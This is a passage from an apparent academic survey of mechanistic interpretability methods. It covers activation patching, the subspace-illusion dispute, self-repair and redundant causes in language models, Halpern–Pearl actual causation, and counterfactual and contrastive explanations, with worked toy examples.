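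The choice of measure matters too, because researchers who use probability can miss heads that work against the right answer. After token replacement, the average probability of the right name was only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean, which for a harmful head meant a drop of about 0.027. They therefore missed one of the two known harmful heads when they used probability, but found both when they used the logit difference. When they replaced all three names with unrelated ones, the probability fell to 0.0005, and they could detect neither head with it.

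The results even depended on which names were corrupted. Patching missed most of the three name movers when the second "John" was corrupted, but almost every method found all three when the first two names were corrupted instead.

Zhang and Nanda recommended replacing tokens whenever possible and measuring logit differences. A year later, Heimersheim and Nanda reported that few people still used noise. They also preferred logit differences, but suggested calculating several measures, since this takes little extra work. Studies from 2026 mostly follow this advice. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which investigates how models count letters, uses clean and corrupted prompts and the fraction given above. So does *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), which scores whole answers because a number may take up several tokens. But *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) still measures changes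 in probability, and it patches in an average over clean runs.

### Is a patch an intervention in Woodward's sense?

Let X be a head's activation and Y the logit difference, and let the intervention I be the command that overwrites X.

Woodward's first condition is that the intervention I causes X, which it does. The second, that I can stop X's other causes from affecting it, holds exactly, because nothing earlier in the network affects X once the command runs. The third, that I affects Y only through X, also holds, since the program writes to no other location and the input stays the same. The fourth is that I is independent of other causes of Y that bypass X. A researcher meets this condition by comparing patched and unpatched runs on the same prompt, but would violate it by patching only short sentences and comparing them with unpatched long ones. Few experiments on living things meet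 Woodward's definition this closely.

The result is different if X is "the subject's number, as the model represents it". A single activation usually holds many kinds of information, and copying all of it may change the output in ways unrelated to number, which is the same problem as with the plant and the high-pressure hose. A closely matched corrupted prompt reduces this risk, because information that is the same in both runs stays the same after the patch. Choosing prompts carefully therefore helps to satisfy the third condition as well as to define the question.

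Woodward does not require X to take a value that the network could reach by itself, but Millière and Buckner add a similar requirement. They hold that an intervention supports a claim about what an activation represents only if the effect could not have come merely from pushing the model outside its training conditions.

### Activations the network would never produce

Interventions often take networks outside their normal range. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) showed this for three popular methods in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. They also proved that for most shapes a set of normal activations can have, swapping single coordinates between members will eventually produce a point outside the set. For example, if the normal activations fill a circle, combining the first coordinate of one point on its edge with the second coordinate of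 another can give a point √2 times as far from the centre.

Some of these changes are harmless because they have no effect on later layers. Others activate what Grant and colleagues call *hidden pathways*, parts of the network that are inactive on all normal inputs. Their example is a small network with three hidden units, which assigns an input to class A if the sum of the units' activations is above zero. To turn a class B activation into a class A activation, they add the average difference between A activations and B activations.

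| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches succeed, but the first works entirely through unit 3, which plays no part in recognising a real A. The first patch therefore shows that adding this vector makes the network answer "A", but it would mislead anyone who took it to show how the network recognises an A.

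### The subspace illusion

This problem became the subject of a dispute about patching along a direction. Many researchers think networks store information in directions that run across many neurons, so they sometimes replace only the part of an activation that lies along one direction. To find a suitable direction, they can use *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which adjusts the direction until patching along it gives the desired outputs.

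Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argued that such a direction may have little to do with how the network works. They illustrate this with a network that copies its input x to its output by way of three hidden units:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x, y = 2h₂ + h₃.

The signal passes through h₃. The unit h₁ varies with the input but is *disconnected* from the output. The unit h₂ would affect the output but is *dormant*, since it is always 0. Suppose the input is 1, so the hidden units are (1, 0, 1), and we patch from an input of 5 along the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally. The two runs differ only in h₁ and h₃, but the patch spreads the difference in h₁ over both h₁ and h₂. The units become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the input had been 5, even though h₃ is still 1.

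Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. They used pairs of prompts such as "John and Mary … John gave" and "Mary and John … John gave", which differ only in the position of the right answer. Copying the position signal from one prompt to the other should make the name movers attend to the wrong name. Because both prompts have the same right answer, the usual fraction would have a denominator close to zero, so they instead measured the percentage by which a patch reduced the original logit difference. A reduction of more than 100% means that the model came to prefer the wrong name on average.

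| What they patched | Direction in an MLP layer | Direction in the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

If the MLP layer carried the position signal, patching the whole layer should have worked, but it did not. Most of the direction's effect also depended on a part of it that does not affect the rest of the model. For the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues used the name movers' inputs to decide what counted as connected, neither check made much difference. GPT-2 small's MLP layers have many disconnected directions because each layer's 3,072 neurons feed into only 768 dimensions. The researchers even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP layer's weights with random numbers.

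The illusion may also explain a puzzle about editing facts. Hase and colleagues (2023) found that a popular method could change what a model says about a subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, by altering layers that did not seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues showed that these edits are roughly equivalent to patching along a direction, so an edit could work by creating a new pathway through the layer.

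### The reply

Some of the researchers who developed DAS disagreed. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and regard these cases as real facts about how information is spread across neurons. They applied the test of removing the disconnected part to the small network's h₃, the one direction that Makelov and colleagues considered obviously sound. The output rose from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20% of the effect remained, and h₃ also seemed to be an illusion by this test.

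This result depends on the length of the vector used for patching. Removing the disconnected part shortens the vector, and Wu and colleagues patch with the shortened one, whereas Makelov and colleagues define patching in terms of vectors of length 1. If one restores the length, patching along what is left of h₃ gives 5 again, but so does patching along what is left of the illusory direction, because the output of this network depends on only one direction in its hidden units. With the shortened vectors, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than h₃ does. The test therefore can't separate the two directions in the toy network with either length. Makelov and colleagues had already noted that the distinction is artificial there, since rotating the hidden units can swap the two directions. They base their argument on real models, where such a rotation would have to mix the MLP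 layer with the residual stream.

Wu and colleagues also questioned the experiments on real models. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They add that a measure based on logit differences can show a large effect even when the behaviour stays the same. If the patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves but the model still gives the same answer. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually share such a signal, so a component is important if patching it consistently removes half of the difference, even if this rarely changes the answer by itself.

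The reply is more convincing about the experiments on facts. Makelov and colleagues fitted each of those directions to a single pair of facts, so a direction might only encode "give the other answer". That objection does not apply to indirect object identification, because they tested those directions on new names, places and sentence templates.

### Testing for hidden pathways

The dispute left open how often patches work by a route the model doesn't normally use. To study this, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, added hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways were inactive on every prompt in the test set, and Liu and Chen could switch them off to see which patches depended on them.

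DAS often used the planted pathways. In a task about choosing "he" or "she", 81% to 100% of successful patches got most of their effect from the pathways when the pathways pushed individual neurons out of their normal range. For prompts such as "The keys near the cabinet", the figure ranged from under 1% in GPT-2 small to 76% in the larger Qwen2.5-7B. These results show what can happen when a shortcut exists, but not how often ordinary models contain one.

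Liu and Chen therefore looked for signs of the problem in unmodified models. At most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range, and none of the successful patches of whole activations did. But when they barred DAS from the most obvious directions, about 30% of the agreement patches that still succeeded in Qwen2.5-7B looked suspicious. In the models with planted pathways, the check caught 80–94% of the bad patches when single neurons left their normal range, but at most 2.6% when only the combination of neurons was unusual.

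A simpler precaution is to measure how far a patched activation lies from normal ones. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score answers during training, flags activations beyond a certain distance. Liu and Chen found such measures unreliable. On the "he" or "she" task, patches that worked by the wrong route tended to lie closer to the nearest normal example than sound patches did. The evidence so far gives little reason to distrust patches of whole activations between similar prompts. When someone has searched for a direction, a successful patch along it is weak evidence until they have also patched the whole component.

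### What a patching result establishes

For an interventionist, one successful patch can be enough for a minimal explanation. The explanation might be the rule that, in this sentence, the model favours "are" when the head has its plural value and "is" when it has its singular value. This rule is true and covers an intervention that changes the answer, but it applies to only two values of one activation in one sentence. Patching across many sentences shows how far the rule holds, though Heimersheim and Nanda caution that the results do not extend beyond the kinds of prompt tested. An unusual activation doesn't make the explanation false, but the explanation may then answer a what-if question about a state the network never enters.

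Patching fits the contrastive account most closely. It explains why the model produced "are" after "keys" but "is" after "key" by identifying an activation that differs between the two runs, as Lipton's difference condition requires. It reveals nothing about what the runs have in common. If a head has the same activation in both, patching it has no effect, even if the model could not produce a verb without that head.

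Patching supplies all three experiments in Craver and colleagues' mechanistic account. Noising blocks the part while the input is present, denoising activates the part without the input, and the clean run shows that the part responds to the input. Copying a whole activation from a real run also meets the requirement that the part's activity match across the experiments. Noising comes close to the further check that Baumgartner and Casini's counterexample makes necessary, because it gives the head the value that the corrupted prompt would have produced while everything running in parallel keeps its clean value. Patching along a direction lacks this advantage. In the subspace illusion, one part of the activation varies with the input and another part affects the output, much like the device in which component A responds to the input only in settings where it makes no difference.

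All this is evidence that the head is part of the mechanism, but a mechanistic explanation also has to show what the head does and how it interacts with the other parts. A head with an effect of 0.75 might read the plural directly from "keys" or pass on a result that an earlier head computed.

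## Redundant causes and causal chains that do not connect

An attention head can help produce an output even if patching the head leaves that output unchanged. Philosophers of causation have long known that an effect need not depend on each of its causes. On David Lewis's 1973 account, an event E depends causally on an event C if E would have occurred had C occurred, and would not have occurred had C not occurred. In a case of *overdetermination*, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment, each hard enough to shatter it. If only one of them had thrown, the bottle would still have shattered, so the shattering depends on neither throw. In a case of *preemption*, Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters the bottle, but Billy's would have shattered it if she had not thrown.

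Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that both problems carry over to research on neural networks. Two simultaneous causes that are each sufficient for an effect are rare in everyday life, but a layer contains many neurons that act at once, and some have similar effects. Engineers can often remove a large part of a trained network without much loss of performance, which suggests that redundancy is common.

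### Two gates and a sum

Let a and b be the activations of two components, each 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and let y be the output. If y = max(a, b), either component is enough to make y = 1, so y is an OR gate. If y = min(a, b), both are needed, so y is an AND gate. The table also includes the sum y = a + b.

| Rule | Clean (1, 1) | One input noised (0, 1) | Corrupted (0, 0) | One input denoised (1, 0) |
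|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = max(a, b) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| y = min(a, b) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| y = a + b | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With an OR gate, noising either input alone changes nothing, while denoising either one restores the output completely. With an AND gate, as in the "Nobel Peace" example from Heimersheim and Nanda, noising either input breaks the output, but denoising only one does not restore it. When the output is a sum of the inputs, both noising and denoising identify each input.

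Activations in real networks vary continuously, so a redundant component seldom has an effect of exactly zero, but the effect can be very small. Suppose y = tanh(a + b), which levels off at 1, and both inputs are 2 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Noising one input lowers y from 0.999 to 0.964, while denoising one raises it from 0 to 0.964. Researchers usually keep only components whose effects exceed some threshold, and Mueller points out that this brings back the all-or-nothing problem.

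Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, searched GPT-2 small for important connections twice, once by noising and once by denoising. They labelled the connections that only noising found as AND, those that only denoising found as OR, and those that both found as sums. To check the labels, they removed one or two connections to the same component. Removing one OR connection had little effect, and removing a second AND connection did little further damage, as expected if the labels were correct. In the indirect object task, the OR connections came almost exclusively from components with the same function, and the AND connections typically came from components with different functions.

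Many searches test connections one at a time and permanently remove any whose removal makes no difference. With an OR gate, such a search discards the first input it tests and keeps the second, so the order of testing determines which one appears in the published circuit. Adding denoising made repeated searches produce more similar circuits, but those circuits were no better at reproducing the model's output, since one input to an OR gate is enough for that.

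### A backup that stays silent

Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of a main component and its backup as an OR gate. The comparison fails if the backup is inactive in the clean run. Let s be a signal in the prompt, 1 in the clean prompt and 0 in the corrupted one. A primary component passes the signal on, and a backup does so only when the primary has not:

p = s, b = s(1 − p), y = p + b.

In the clean run, the primary component p is 1, its backup b is 0 and the output y is 1. In the corrupted run, all three are 0. If we noise p, b rises to 1 and y stays at 1. Denoising p restores y. Patching b in either direction does nothing, because its activation is 0 in both runs. Noising therefore identifies neither component, and denoising identifies only p. Removing p and b together takes y to 0.

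Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove a more general result in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. In the intact model, a silent backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, the same effect when removed, and the same effect on the output when changed very slightly, so no score based on these quantities can tell them apart.

In this example, simple ablation misses both the primary component and the backup, whereas Mueller says that in cases of preemption it would miss only the backup. Mueller's description is right when the backup makes up for only part of the ablation's effect, which seems to be the usual case in language models.

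### How much language models compensate

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. They measured the importance of each layer in two ways. A layer's *direct effect* is what it adds to the logit of the model's preferred token, with everything else held fixed. Its *total effect* is how much that logit changes when they replace the layer's output and let later layers respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since removing a layer could also disrupt the layers after it.

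For layers in the middle of the network, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Some of this came from a later attention layer that contributed more than usual. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. The rest came from late MLPs, which normally lower the preferred token's logit but now lowered it less. The model compensated even though it was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Earlier researchers had suggested that models learn to compensate because of dropout.

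Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads from several families of models while the models processed ordinary text. If a head's direct effect is 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, they count the remaining 0.3 as *self-repair*. Many heads in later layers showed it, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes removing a helpful head even improved the prediction. Part of the repair comes from rescaling rather than from other components. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division magnifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect, on average across many layers.

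The best-documented case of redundant causes is the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. When Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers (the heads that copy the right name to the output), the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in this task to the two heads that normally lower the right answer's logit, and finds that the backup heads compensate by a different mechanism.

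"Compensation" covers two causal structures, erasure and backup. In Rushing and Nanda's example of *erasure*, an early component adds 1 to a logit, and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the early component also removes the response, so the logit falls by 0.3. No other component has taken over the early one's role, so 0.3 is the correct answer for an interventionist who asks what difference the early component made to the output. With a true backup, another component takes over a role it would not otherwise have played, and the small effect hides how the model normally gets its answer.

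Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair is always the release of an opposition that was already there. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried over half of the total effect on the verdict. They then set these neurons to a range of values, using a scale λ on which 1 is the normal value, 0 is neutral and −1 is the value for the opposite verdict. A component that switches on only in an emergency should stay flat and then jump. Instead, the contribution of most later components followed a straight line,

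E(λ) = own + γλ,

where "own" is a constant and γ is negative if the component works against the neurons' signal. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted intermediate values to within a median of 9% of each component's range.

This is good evidence that the response is gradual, though it comes mainly from one task. Other heads can still take over gradually. One set contributes 0.57 with the name movers present and 1.68 without them, so it does extra work even if its contribution rises along a straight line. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) also separates increased contributions from weaker suppression and rescaling. After ten retrieval heads were removed from GPT-2 XL, other parts of the model restored 0.97 logits, of which 0.51 came from components that contributed more.

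Opposition between components is common in undisturbed models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven open model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. GPT-2 was one of the two exceptions, but it still repairs itself, so this layer-to-layer correction cannot fully explain self-repair.

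For most purposes, partial compensation is a manageable problem. Rushing and Nanda note that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so an important head still stands out after losing much of its measured effect. Most errors will involve borderline components. Mueller objects to accepting these errors because models may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, and researchers would then consistently miss the more redundant kinds.

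### When A affects B and B affects C

For Lewis, a chain of dependences linking an effect to its cause was enough for causation, even if the effect did not depend directly on the cause. Ned Hall illustrated an odd consequence of this with the example of a hiker. A boulder rolls towards the hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder, and the survival depends on the ducking, yet it would be strange to say that the boulder caused the hiker to survive, because the hiker would have survived without it.

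The same thing happens in a network with erasure. Suppose component A adds 2 to a logit difference C, and a later component B reads A's output and subtracts 2 from C. Removing A also stops B's subtraction, so C stays the same. Removing B alone raises C by 2. A therefore affects B, and B affects C, but A has no net effect on C.

Even when there is only one path from A to C, A can affect B and B can affect C without A affecting C. Let A be 1 or 0, with B = A + 2 and C = min(B, 1). Changing A from 1 to 0 lowers B from 3 to 2, but C stays at 1. C still depends on B, because setting B to 0 would change C to 0.

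Mueller cites two conditions from Joseph Halpern that together guarantee that dependence carries over from A to C:

1. For every value that B can take, some value of A produces it.
2. Every causal path from A to C goes through B.

The erasure example violates the second condition and the single-path example violates the first. Mueller expects both conditions to fail in most networks, because many neurons influence any given B and the number of paths between two neurons grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. Mueller thinks the most likely exceptions are bottlenecks such as the whole residual stream, which all the information has to pass through. But a bottleneck is not enough, because the single-path example has one and still fails when the contrasts don't match. A explains why B is 3 rather than 2, but C depends on B being 3 rather than 0. If the contrasts match and there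 is no other path, C must depend on A. To test a chain, a researcher should therefore give B the value it takes when A changes, not a value from an unrelated prompt.

An arrow in a causal graph of a network represents only the effect of one component on the next. Mueller advises against inferring from the arrows A → B → C that A affects C. *Path patching* can show how A affects C by letting a change in one component reach only one chosen later component. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend it for determining whether one head acts through another or acts directly while the other adjusts its signal.

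The opposite mistake is to delete every component that has no measurable effect on the output. Earlier researchers had studied how Pythia-70M, a small language model, continues numbered lists. Their graph contained a feature for "the next item in a sequence" that had no arrows leading into it. Mueller repeated the search to explain that feature's activation instead of the model's output. Mueller found features that detect particular numbers, which feed into features for sequences of numbers and then for increasing sequences. However, such graphs grow quickly, and this one also included a feature for numbered citations, which may only reflect Mueller's choice of texts.

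### Testing components together

The obvious remedy for redundancy is to remove components in combination, but the number of combinations grows quickly. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so testing each head takes 144 experiments, testing every pair takes 10,296, and testing every group of three takes 487,344. There are about 2 × 10⁴³ possible groups of any size.

Noising and denoising together take only 288 experiments, but they miss silent backups. Mueller suggests also injecting high activations into inactive components. In the example above, setting b to 1 in the corrupted run would restore y and reveal the backup. However, like other artificial activations, the injected value may be one the network never produces.

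Gong and colleagues start from a set of components already known to matter. They measure how much removing each other component changes the output, first with the known set in place and then without it, and rank the components by how much the effect grows. This takes about two runs per candidate. Without using the list of known backups, the method ranked a backup head above a non-backup head about 94% of the time, against 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. When they started from the wrong three heads, chosen because removing them did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%. Across other groups of heads and another task, the ranking agreed only weakly with direct measurements of which heads compensated for the removed ones, with an average correlation of 0.12. The method also needs a starting set, so it cannot help when no member of a redundant group has been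 found.

Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of an *actual cause* offers a different remedy, which is to hold the backup still. In Halpern's later version, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. X does have the value x, and the outcome does occur.
2. For some other value x′ and some set of other variables, the outcome would not occur if X were x′ and those variables kept their actual values.
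3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

In the silent backup case, if we hold b at its actual value of 0 and remove p, the output falls to 0, so p is an actual cause. The boulder is not a cause of the hiker's survival, because without it the hiker survives whether or not we hold the ducking fixed. In the OR gate case, neither input is a cause alone, but the two together are, so each is part of a cause.

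McGrath and colleagues suggested that this framework might settle whether to credit the layer that normally produces the effect or the parts that replace it. In the undisturbed run, the definition supports crediting the layer that produced the effect. Gong and colleagues ran this kind of experiment when they removed the name movers while holding the eight backup heads at their normal outputs, and the logit difference fell by a further 0.57.

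The second condition is hard to check because the variables held fixed can be any subset of the rest. For one head in GPT-2 small, that means up to 2¹⁴³ choices among the other heads alone. Two of these choices are easy to test. Holding nothing fixed gives the total effect, and holding every other component fixed gives the direct effect. A component is an actual cause if changing it alters the outcome in either test, but it may still be one if neither test shows an effect. In McGrath and colleagues' experiments, early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, since they act through later layers. An early component with a perfect backup would therefore show no effect on either measure. To detect it, a researcher would have to hold the backup fixed while letting the components that carry the early one's signal change, which requires knowing which components play each role.

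## Counterfactual examples that explain an output by changing the input

A researcher has to find a backup component before holding it fixed, but can change a model's input without knowing anything about its components. A lender can tell a rejected applicant, "If your income had been £45,000 instead of £30,000, you would have got the loan," without knowing how the model works inside. A *counterfactual example* is an altered input like this one, as close as possible to the original, for which the model outputs the foil (here, approval) instead of the fact (rejection).

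In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed such explanations for people affected by automated decisions. They wanted to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time, and argued that none of these aims requires explaining the model's internal logic.

### Finding the nearest input with a different output

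Training adjusts a network's weights to fit the data. To find a counterfactual example, Wachter and colleagues keep the weights fixed and adjust the input instead. For a model f, an original input x and a target output y′, they look for the x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The first term measures how far the output is from the target, and d measures how far the new input is from the old one. In practice, the method solves for x′ with a small λ, then raises λ and solves again until the output is close enough to the target. The search can get stuck in a local minimum, so the method runs it from several random starting points and keeps the best result.

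For the distance, they suggest

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ,

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how much feature k typically varies in the data. Dividing by it makes changes cheaper in features that vary a lot. Using absolute differences instead of squares favours changing a few features and leaving the rest alone.

The small network from earlier, with h = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and y = 2h, shows that the explanation can depend on d even when the network stays the same. The network gives 4 for the input (3, 1). To explain why it gave 4 rather than 6, we look for the nearest input that gives 6, which requires x₁ − x₂ = 3. If d adds up squared differences, that input is (3.5, 0.5), so the explanation includes both features. If d adds up absolute differences, then (4, 1), (3, 0) and every point on the line segment between them are equally near. If d also divides each absolute difference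 by the feature's MAD, and x₁ has twice the MAD of x₂, the nearest input is (4, 1) and the explanation includes only x₁.

Wachter and colleagues demonstrated this with a network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, their earlier grade average (GPA) and their score on the LSAT, an entrance exam. They asked which input values would have given each student an average predicted grade. The table shows the results for the three white students, with GPA first and LSAT second.

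| Student | Actual | Nearest by squared differences | Nearest by MAD-weighted differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.1, 39.0 | 1.5, 38.4 | 3.1, 34.0 |
| B | 3.7, 48.0 | −1.6, 45.9 | 3.7, 32.4 |
| C | 2.7, 18.3 | 8.4, 20.6 | 2.7, 34.9 |

Measuring distance by squared differences makes GPA look decisive and produces impossible grades, because GPA has a much smaller range than the LSAT, so changing it adds little to the distance. With the weighted distance, the counterfactuals change only the LSAT score.

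The distance also assumes that each feature can change while the others stay the same. Wachter and colleagues accept this, partly because it would be very hard to build a causal model of how a person's characteristics affect one another. The assumption is harmless for explaining how the model responds to its inputs, but it matters more to an applicant who wants advice, since earning more might require a change of career that alters other inputs too.

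### Explaining one class or word against another

In the early 2020s, two groups developed methods that use a foil to explain language models. Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, studied classifiers that turn a text into a vector h and score each class with its own weight vector. They subtract the foil's weights from the fact's and keep only the part of h that lies along the resulting direction, u. In the earlier three-token example, where h is (3, 1), u is (0, 2) for P against Q, which leaves (0, 1). For P against R, u is (2, 0), which leaves (3, 0). In both cases, keeping only this part of h doesn't change the logit difference between fact and foil.

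Jacovi and colleagues test whether a factor matters to the contrast by removing it and measuring how much the fact's share of the probability, p(fact) / (p(fact) + p(foil)), falls. They remove words by masking and concepts by iterative nullspace projection.

They first tested a model that decides whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Such models tend to choose "entails" when all the main words of the second sentence also occur in the first. Erasing information about this overlap lowered the share of "entails" relative to "neither" by 0.433, but relative to "contradicts" by only 0.006. The overlap therefore helps explain why the model chose "entails" rather than "neither", but has little to do with why it didn't choose "contradicts".

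Another model guessed people's professions from short biographies. Erasing gender had its largest effect, 0.804, on the choice of "paralegal" rather than "attorney", followed by 0.225 for "professor" rather than "teacher". In the data, 9% of paralegals and 62% of attorneys were men. However, masking names and pronouns lowered the share of "paralegal" against "attorney" by only about 0.105 on average. This may be because other words in a biography also hint at gender, or because the erasure removed more than gender, and these results don't distinguish between the two explanations. The erasure also removes only linear information from the last layer, so even if it has no effect, earlier layers may still have used the concept.

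A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens rather than a few classes. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) used the example "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continued with "barking". Ordinary attribution methods often give most weight to the last word, here "from", which explains why the next word ends in "-ing" but not why it is "barking". Yin and Neubig applied three such methods to the difference between two tokens' scores. "Dog" helped explain why the model chose "barking" rather than "crying", and "stop" helped explain why it chose "barking" rather than "walking". One of the methods, erasure, is close to a counterfactual example because it blanks out each word in turn and measures how much the chosen token's lead over the alternative shrinks.

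In the first of two evaluations, they took 12 grammatical patterns and decided in advance which word should determine the model's choice. For example, "teenagers" should lead it to choose "themselves" over "herself". The contrastive scores generally picked out this word better than the ordinary scores, which did not always beat random ones. This test assumes that the model uses the same word a grammarian would. If it used the wrong word, an accurate explanation would score badly.

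In the other test, ten graduate students in machine learning saw the beginning of a sentence and two candidate words, and guessed which word GPT-2 had given the higher probability. They gave 4,000 answers in all.

| Explanation | Correct guesses, ordinary version | Correct guesses, contrastive version |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 64.00% | 65.62% |
| Erasure | 63.12% | 64.62% |

Without any explanation, participants correctly guessed GPT-2's choice of word 61.38% of the time. Yin and Neubig report that contrastive explanations were significantly better than ordinary ones, but the gains are small. In the half of the examples where GPT-2 had chosen the wrong word, accuracy rose only from 48.25% without an explanation to 52.25% with either type of contrastive explanation. Random guessing would give 50%, so the explanations did little to help people anticipate the model's mistakes.

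### Ties, combined edits and missing counterfactuals

As the small network shows, several inputs can be equally close. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactual examples, because the first may involve something they can't change. A single example can also be misleading. In the law school data, the counterfactuals for both black students changed their race to white, while those for the white students left race unchanged. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the facts on which the decision depends. A lender free to choose among several could pick one that doesn't mention race.

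The black students' counterfactuals also changed their LSAT scores. When an edit combines several changes, all of them mattered if the search found the nearest input, because undoing an unnecessary change would give a nearer one. But searches often stop before finding the nearest input, so the edit may include unnecessary changes. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) describes an applicant whose nearly minimal counterfactual also changes their gender from female to male. Gender then looks like a cause of the refusal even if it had no effect. One can check for this by undoing each change separately and running the model again.

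*Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) extends counterfactual explanation to generated text by looking for changes to a prompt that alter how a separate classifier rates the response for political bias, toxicity or negative sentiment. According to the paper, the method is poorly suited to explaining a system's default behaviour. If a model is negative about everything, there may be no counterfactual prompt that changes the rating. The search also takes a lot of computation for long prompts, because it has to run the model on many variants.

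Searching over combinations helps when causes are redundant. If a prompt contains two insults and either is enough to provoke a toxic reply, the smallest edit that prevents the reply deletes both.

### When the nearest input is an adversarial example

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model misclassifies it. Finding one is essentially the same problem as finding a counterfactual explanation, which is why Wachter and colleagues called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name". In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) identified conditions under which popular methods for generating the two are equivalent, and bounded how far apart their solutions can be. This similarity is awkward because people regard counterfactuals as explanations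 but adversarial examples as baffling failures.

Wachter and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples differ from counterfactual explanations because they spread tiny changes over many pixels and lie outside the space of real images. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reject both suggestions, because other researchers had shown that changing a single pixel is usually enough to make a network misclassify an image, and that some adversarial images still work after someone prints and photographs them. They argue that the difference is whether the changed features mean something to people, as income does and the brightness of a single pixel does not. They conclude that explaining networks that work on raw data requires finding meaning in the hidden layers.

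Freiesleben replies that meaningful features can be adversarial too. For example, an applicant might get a loan by falsely claiming to have two more pets. Freiesleben's definition requires an adversarial example to be misclassified, but a counterfactual example may be classified correctly, so a classifier that never made a mistake would have counterfactual examples but no adversarial ones.

This distinguishes the two well, but it doesn't settle whether an adversarial example explains anything. The correct label plays no part in what a trained model computes. If changing one pixel turns "cat" into "dog", the output depends on that pixel, and an engineer should want to know that. But the example doesn't give a person a generalisation to apply to the next image. Freiesleben cites Ilyas and colleagues (2019), who found that adversarial examples exploit patterns in the training data that predict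 the class but that people don't use. If so, an explanation in terms of those patterns could be accurate and even general, but still fail Räz's requirement that people be able to grasp it.

### What a changed input reveals about internal causes

In *Position*, Karimi (2026) separates the question of why a model made a particular decision from the question of how its internal mechanisms work, and assigns counterfactual examples to the first. Counterfactual examples can't reveal the mechanism, because systems that work differently can have the same ones, whatever distance we use. The small network described earlier has the same counterfactual examples as the alternative procedure, which starts by finding the larger input. Intervening inside the two systems reveals the difference. For the input (3, 1), overwriting the network's hidden unit with 3 changes the output from 4 to 6. Overwriting the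 result of the procedure's first step with 3 changes nothing, because that result was already 3.

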